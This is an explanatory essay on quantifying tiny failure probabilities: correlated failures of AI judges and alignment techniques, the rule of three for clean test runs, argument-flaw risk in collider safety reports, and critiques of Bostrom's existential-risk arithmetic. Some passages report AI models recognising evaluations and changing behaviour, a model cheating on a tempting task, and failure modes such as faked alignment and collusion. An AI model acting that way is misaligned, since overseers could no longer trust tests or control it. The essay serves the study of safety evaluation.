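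Random guessing may also be too low a baseline for judging the agreement. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may choose those more often. Part of the agreement could therefore come from how the questions were written, though a user who trusts the shared wrong answer is misled either way.

A hiring simulation in the same paper shows that applying to more firms can help much less when the firms' models agree. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake.

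Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question in each run. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1, now an old OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in most cases, but in those cases that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, OpenAI's models and two of Anthropic's shared wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

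*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures directly. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 cases, and both missed the same case 5.2% of the time. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been 1.1%. Together the judges therefore provide 1.3 nines of protection instead of 2.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

No one can yet measure how often techniques for aligning very powerful AI systems would fail together. Dung and Mai approach the question by reasoning about the conditions in which each technique might fail. They consider seven such conditions:

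- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety, including any loss of performance
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in general
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
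- systems generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways

The table counts how many of these conditions threaten each technique, according to Dung and Mai's own summary table.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a system's answers, and training reinforces the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI system does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
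| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue | 1, and 2 unclear |
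| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and training passes on the combined skill | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to adopt, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. All three rely on the same standard way of training models, which makes them more likely to fail together. Using all three could therefore add much less protection than three independent safeguards would.

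Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate could expose a system that is only pretending to share human goals, which representation engineering might miss. Unlike debate, representation engineering doesn't depend on AI systems refusing to collude, or on judging being easier than doing. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that threatens both is dangerous generalisation, which also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, but it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

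Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory and highly uncertain. Their table doesn't always match their discussion. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from collusion in the table, but warn in the text that it may be prone to collusion.

A larger limitation is that counting shared conditions doesn't measure how strongly failures are correlated. Two techniques that share five very unlikely failure conditions could be less likely to fail together than two that share a single, nearly certain one. Estimating the chance of joint failure requires the probability of each condition and the chance that each technique fails when it holds. Dung and Mai give neither, but they do list suspected common causes that researchers could investigate.

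### Choosing the next safeguard

The number of nines that a new safeguard adds depends on how it performs when the existing ones have failed:

nines added = −log₁₀(chance that the new safeguard fails, given that the existing ones have failed).

A safeguard's overall failure rate can be a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Suppose a system already has an alarm that fails 10% of the time, and the operators can afford one more safeguard. They could buy a better alarm of the same design, which fails 5% of the time, and only when the old alarm fails too. Or they could train a team of human inspectors, who miss 20% of emergencies, independently of the alarm.

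| | Fails overall | Fails when the old alarm has failed | Both fail | Nines added | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better alarm | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.3 | 500 |
| Inspectors | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.7 | 200 |

The inspectors fail four times as often as the better alarm, but they add more than twice as many nines and leave fewer than half as many expected deaths. They would be the better choice as long as they missed fewer than half of all emergencies. Dung and Mai similarly think that funders of AI research should often prefer a technique that fails for unusual reasons to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

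Diversity can make up for only so much unreliability, though. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method very different from the best one may be so much worse that using the best one twice is safer. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their hiring simulation. Firms did best at hiring suitable people when they used the newest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

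A developer choosing between safeguards should therefore test each candidate on the cases that the existing ones miss. Finding 100 such cases takes about 1,000 tests if the existing safeguards stop 90% of cases (one nine), and about a million if they stop 99.99% (four nines).

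## Can anyone know that a failure probability is very small?

Every calculation so far has assumed a failure probability. Real planners have to estimate it, either by testing a system and counting the failures or by arguing from how it works that it will rarely fail. Both methods become less trustworthy as the probability gets smaller.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a developer tests an AI system n times without a failure. If the tests are independent and the system fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

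(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996) rounded up.

| Nines to show | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 3 million |
| 9 | 3 billion |

Even a good system can easily fail at least once in a run this long. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it completes the run without a failure only 22% of the time. A developer who wants to show 99.99% reliability and still allow for one failure needs about 47,000 tests.

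*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. A model that refuses all 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set could still give a harmful answer 0.57% of the time, so a perfect score shows only 2.2 nines.

A perfect test score can be strong evidence about common failures but nearly worthless as evidence about rare ones. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model gives harmful answers as often as the old one or half as often. If the old model's rate was 1%, 520 harmless answers from the new model shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the old rate was 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

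Tougher tests can help. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Achieving the same increase with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them in the case of the 0.1% rate. But Kaur's success rates are invented, and a developer would have to know both rates for the actual attackers. If attackers succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, their failure provides no evidence that a model is safe.

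### Software that would take a million years to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

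Testers could try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting how fast the failure rate falls, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program. Removing six bugs had cut its failure probability from 98% per input to 0.08%. On the extended line, the program would be good enough for the flight computer after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

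Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because someone then has to show that they rarely fail together. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should expect next. If the tester starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, then

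chance of running for another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for at least another 1,000 hours without one, and a 95% chance of running for at least another 53. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

Testers may have some evidence before they begin. They might know that the same company's earlier products worked well, or have a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accept both as evidence but doubt that they are enough to show that a failure probability is very small. Their formula gives a company's next product a 95% chance of meeting its safety target if the last 20 all met theirs and nothing else is known. A proof can contain mistakes, and it covers a formal description of the program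 and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheaper computing now lets engineers simulate far longer tests, but point out that engineers may still doubt whether the simulator is accurate and whether the test correctly identifies right answers. They also correct readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of four or five nines, explaining that how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard instead.

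Chatbots are easier to test than flight computers because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and 30,000 prompts cost little to run. But people also use chatbots far more. To show from experience alone that ChatGPT had a 99% chance of going a year without a given kind of failure, OpenAI would need about 300 years without one at the same level of use.

### Tests that a model can recognise

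The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the tests differ from real use in a known way, developers can correct for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends sorting test cases into classes and weighting each class by how often it is expected to come up in practice. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of programming questions and 1% of medical ones, and 90% of the tests are about programming. The model will fail 0.19% of the tests overall, but if users ask about the two subjects equally often, it will fail on 0.55% of their questions.

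Weighting cannot correct for kinds of use that the tests leave out. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to estimate the chance that a system will next fail in a way nobody has seen before, but it also relies on independent tests.

A harder problem is that AI models can often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

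These models were answering a direct question, so they might not notice a test unprompted, and might not behave differently if they did. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not be typical. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. Reading a model's written reasoning won't catch every case, because Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model doesn't always mention that it suspects a test.

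Some evidence suggests that models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. When Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Opus 4.6, the model cooperated slightly more with harmful requests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

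But models can also behave worse in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. When they realised it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61% of the time, compared with only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

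It is harder to show that catastrophe is very unlikely if a model behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 3,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the developer has shown 99.9% reliability instead of 99.99%. If the model recognises every test, the developer has no such evidence, and another million tests of the same kind wouldn't provide any.

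### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Nobody can test a catastrophe thousands of times, so estimates of its probability usually come from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is really the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The full probability also has to include the case where it isn't:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

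Suppose a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

risk = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so the reader should believe in six nines of safety rather than nine. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so another calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

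The result depends heavily on the two guesses about flaws.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 8.7 |

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw from the rate at which journals retract scientific papers. In a large medical database, the rate was about six in 100,000. A statistical model they cite suggests that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound for serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when someone notices the problem. The comparison is loose, because some retractions are for misconduct and a safety report in physics may get more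 checking than an ordinary medical paper.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his day didn't include radioactivity, which helps to keep the planet warm. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. As for calculations, hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives may depend on them. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts do better, but probably not many orders of magnitude better, and suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

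Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion nearly always raises the estimate, because the true probability can be much higher than that figure but lower by at most one in a billion. This holds even though flawed arguments in general can overstate a risk as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues also admit that their own argument could be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report at face value, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

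### Thirty steps to a safe collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States relied heavily on a 1999 analysis that put this risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis started from the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

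The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated yearly risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival shows such collisions are safe. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet that had survived. RHIC's five years without a disaster were also poor evidence, since by the exact form of the 3/n rule they exclude only yearly risks above 45%. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

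That case supports both sides. It shows that experts can miss a flaw in an argument about the safety of the whole planet, but also that such a flaw doesn't mean the danger is real, since repairing the argument produced an even lower estimate of the risk.

Another worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva was that it might create a black hole. Physicists have published no probability for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. That would be 40 nines of safety. It's hard to believe that any human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure.

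The published analysis of the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano is more convincing than the number because it gives three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. Any black holes the LHC produced would be so small that they should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If they are both stable and neutral, they should either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Adding a second independent argument can greatly reduce the overall risk. In the one-in-a-billion example, if each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed one time in a million, and the overall risk would drop to about two in a billion.

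Ord and colleagues still didn't think the report was enough. If the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, the overall risk of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and called for more work by people from outside physics.

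The method's weak point is that hardly anyone, as they say, has any idea how large the risk is if the safety argument is flawed. Someone who thought the black-hole story far-fetched before reading the report might put that risk at one in a million, and the LHC would pass easily, while someone who thought it plausible might say 1%, and the LHC would fail. The method shows what they disagree about but doesn't settle it.

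Very low probability estimates can be reliable when there is a way to check them. Lottery operators know the odds of a jackpot precisely, and a model that predicts both large disasters and small, frequent ones can be tested against the small ones. For other cases, Ord and colleagues recommend having independent groups repeat the calculations and a team of critics argue that the danger is real.

### Two nines or six

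People who are unsure how safe a system is may be tempted to average their estimates in nines. Suppose engineers think the invented system is equally likely to have two nines of safety per year or six. The average is four nines, or a 0.01% chance of disaster. But the average of the two probabilities is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.0001% ≈ 0.5%,

which is 2.3 nines. Averaging the nines makes the risk look 50 times smaller than it is.

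The error can reverse a decision. Suppose a measure would halve the risk for $1 billion a year, and the government values a life at $10 million. The measure would save an expected 5,000 lives a year with two nines and 0.5 with six. The average is about 2,500 lives, at $400,000 each. A planner who assumed four nines would expect it to save only 50, at $20 million each, and turn it down.

The worse estimate can account for almost all of the overall risk even when it is much less likely to be correct. If the engineers give a 10% chance to two nines (a 1% failure probability) and a 90% chance to six nines (0.0001%), the overall failure probability is about 0.1%, or three nines.

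The chance that a safety claim is wrong can also be much larger than the failure probability it states. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that people can rarely be certain that such a claim is true. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure is at most one in a million, but can't say how likely the system is to fail if that is wrong. In the worst case it would then be certain to fail, so the expert can guarantee only that the overall probability of failure is no more than about 1%.

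### Multiplying guesses

People often estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps: developers build extremely capable systems, the systems have harmful goals, people give them wide access, oversight fails, the systems seize power, and nobody manages to take it back. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets 1.6%.

As with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories, each figure should be the chance of the step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If people have already given wide access to capable systems with harmful goals, oversight is probably poor. If the six conditional probabilities are 50%, 70%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the result is 18%, more than 11 times as high. Ignoring the earlier steps can also make the estimate too high, for instance if early misbehaviour would frighten governments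 into acting.

The number of steps also matters. People don't like to say that anything is 97% likely when they are guessing, so they may give every step about 80%, however many steps they divide the story into.

| Number of steps | Result if every step gets 80% | Average needed per step for a result of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 93% |
| 20 | 1% | 97% |

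Listing many separate routes to disaster and giving each a modest probability can just as easily make the risk look large. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance of at least one disaster. A useful check is to estimate the overall risk directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

When the probabilities are unknown, the estimated risk can come out very low or very high depending on how the model is set up. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires several failures together, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. Suppose a reader has no idea how likely four possible failures are and gives each 50%. If catastrophe requires all four, as it does in the survival stories, its probability is 6.25%. If any one would cause it, the probability is 93.75%. The two estimates differ only because of the model's structure, since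 the multiplication adds no evidence about AI.

Allowing for shared uncertainty raises the conjunctive model's estimate and lowers the disjunctive model's, which brings the two closer together. The reader may say 50% because all four failures could be likely (90% each) or all four unlikely (10% each), depending on how hard AI safety turns out to be. The conjunctive model then gives 65.6% in the first case and 0.01% in the second, for an average of 33%. The disjunctive model gives 99.99% and 34%, for an average of 67%. An AI forecaster who quotes a very low or very high figure from a long chain of guesses has probably treated the guesses as more independent than they are.

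### Acting on a number nobody trusts

Ladkin (2005) advises engineers working on safety-critical software to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Some people go further and say that estimates of a tiny probability of catastrophe are too unreliable to guide action. They argue that if the true probability could be a thousand times higher or lower, so could the expected loss, and a planner could use it to justify almost anything. Ord and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that doubt about a tiny estimate is a reason to act on a higher one.

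Both sides reject the original number but disagree about what should replace it. Ignoring the estimate usually means treating the risk as zero, which requires even more confidence than estimating it at one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is also a choice, so risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

But Ord and colleagues' argument about risks doesn't carry over to tiny benefits. Doubt about a very low probability mostly pushes it up, because a probability can't be less than zero. A project can do harm as well as good, so doubt about a tiny benefit can push the estimate either way. Suppose a charity argues that its work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If projects with flawed arguments raise the risk by one in 100,000 on average, the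 expected harm is one in 100 million, ten times the claimed benefit. If they are as likely to help as to harm, the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues similarly note that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, which leaves no reason to ban it.

Planners can sometimes pay to reduce the doubt. If a study showed that the invented system had six nines rather than two, the government could skip the measure that costs $1 billion a year. If two and six nines are equally likely, the study would save about $500 million a year on average, so it would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than that.

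## What is a small reduction worth if later risks remain?

Even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can look like an extraordinary bargain if its benefits include everyone who might live afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation of this kind. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagines one billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save

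10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation, or 100 million. Bostrom considers these assumptions conservative, because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for the whole billion years. If other dangers remain, one of them may end the future that the measure was meant to protect.

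### The value of getting through one century

A simple model, due to Toby Ord, allows for later dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. To enjoy the third century, humanity has to survive all three, so the future is worth

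v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

Now suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The measure raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so

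gain = f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk adds 0.5v, where v is the value of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. A higher risk gives the measure more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v.

If risk is 20% per century, one further nine that lasts only this century lowers this century's risk to 2% and adds 0.9v to the value of the future, which would otherwise be 4v. The same nine would add 8.2v if it lasted ten centuries, 39v if it lasted a hundred, and 45v if it applied to every century from now on.

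A second nine for this century alone would add just 0.09v, because little of this century's risk is left to remove, but a second permanent nine would raise the value of the future from 49v to 499v. Permanent nines don't have diminishing returns in this model, because each one makes the expected future about ten times as long.

This century's risk may also differ from the risk in later centuries. If later centuries all carry the same risk, the gain from a one-off cut is

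gain = f × v × (this century's risk ÷ later risk per century).

We can put Bostrom's numbers into the same model. With one billion people living for a hundred years, v is one billion lives, and absolute risk this century falls by 10⁻⁸.

| Later risk per century | Expected lives saved by Bostrom's cut |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million |

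Bostrom's figure of 100 million therefore requires about seven nines of safety in every later century.

### Three charges against the calculation

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad makes three objections to calculations like Bostrom's. The objections are directed at longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The final version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), appeared in the journal *Ethics*.

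Thorstad's first objection is that Bostrom focuses on cumulative risk when he should look at period risk. He accepts that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false, but calls it misleading. Cutting risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 100 million lives only if it raises the chance of surviving the entire billion years by that much. If risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries requires a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A cut that sounds tiny could therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, sustained by generations whom nobody alive today can control.

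Ord disputes this in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agrees that surviving a billion years takes a risk of about one in a billion per year, but says the measure itself only has to get humanity through the present danger, and something else may make later centuries safe. He adds that such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years.

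Dan Keys makes a similar point with numbers in a comment on the blog version, Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (2023). Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the next billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% raises the chance of surviving both periods by 10⁻⁸. That increase of 0.01 percentage points in the first chance is modest, but it is 10,000 times the cut that Bostrom describes.

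Ord and Keys are right that the measure need not produce the later safety. But Ord also suggests that Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance of such safety, say one in a million. At those odds, a billion safe years would add only 100 expected lives to the value of Bostrom's cut, far short of the figure of 100 million. Ord thinks the true chance is much higher.

### Other ways to die

Thorstad's second criticism is that estimates for one hazard ignore background risk. His main example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats, and assume that without such an extinction, humanity would keep a population of ten billion for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of the risk, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates this cost with a constant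 total risk from all hazards.

| What the programme does | Cost per life-year, total risk 20% per century | Cost per life-year, total risk 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts biological risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Cuts biological risk in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The biological programme saves one for less only if the total risk is low and the cut in risk lasts. Whether the cut lasts matters more when the total risk is low, because humanity is then likely to survive longer and benefit for longer. Limiting the cut to one century makes each life-year five times as expensive at a total risk of 20% and a hundred times as expensive at 1%.

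Ord answers that a million years is the lifespan of a typical species, and that assuming a permanently high risk would be more contentious. If humanity had even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, that chance alone would contribute 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan. He concedes that if the risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large", and starts to approach what present lives alone would justify. Another reader asked why a permanently high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this the heart of the disagreement, which it probably is.

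### A smaller future population

Bostrom's assumption of a billion people alive at a time may also be too high. Thorstad's third charge is that longtermists ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support when they should ask how many it is likely to have. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settled at 1.66 worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe ended humanity first. Bostrom's reduction in risk could then save at most about 300 future lives in expectation.

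The obvious reply is that groups who have many children will eventually make up most of the population. Ryan Greenblatt makes a version of this argument in the discussion under Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025). He adds that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. Thorstad doubts the first point because birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. He accepts that digital populations might grow far more than human ones, which would give longtermists a reason to pay more attention to digital populations.

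Thorstad also shows that slower growth matters in a much more optimistic future. A model by Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on health care with spending it on lowering the chance of extinction within the next thousand years. In the model, humanity then spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the later risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

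Ord still thinks the number of people a place could support is a better guide than projecting today's birth rates for millions of years. He would add a permanent population collapse to the list of possibilities, but doesn't expect it to change the average much. That seems right if large populations remain reasonably likely, because a 50% chance of collapse would only halve the average. The 20 to 30 billion figure is more useful as a reason not to assume a huge population by default than as a forecast for the next million years.

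### Does a high risk weaken the case?

Thorstad concludes that reducing extinction risk can be less valuable when the risk is high. This happens even in the simple model if the reduction is absolute. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.5v if the risk is 2% in every century, but only 0.05v if it is 20%.

The effect is stronger if later centuries are worth more than this one. Suppose the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then adds 50v at a constant risk of 0.2%, but 0.5v at 20%. If value instead grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut adds 49,950v at 0.2% and 4.5v at 20%.

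Campaigners against extinction who warn that the risk is very high and sceptics who call it low may therefore each be helping the other side's case. Ord broadly agrees and says he made the same point in *The Precipice*.

The conclusion depends on assuming that the risk is the same now and later. If this century's risk rises from 2% to 20% and later risks stay the same, removing a tenth of it becomes ten times as valuable. Only risk in later centuries weakens the case for reducing this century's risk. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a severe one-time danger, and that the world will be much safer if it survives, can consistently believe that reducing the risk is extremely valuable.

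### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous passage a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either does so or learns to control that power. *High risk, low reward* treats this idea as the best way to hold both that present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and lower afterwards.

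| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for the case of two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.) A full nine would be worth nine times as much in every cell. The perilous period has to be short because humanity must survive the rest of it too. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to stay alive on Saturday, while the second is almost certain to die within the year whatever happens on Saturday.

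Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how this would lower the risk. If all nations acted as one, for instance, they would count the whole world's losses, not just their own. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so for them this would make extinction at most about twenty times as important. Thorstad thinks that is far too little to produce the fall in risk that the argument needs.

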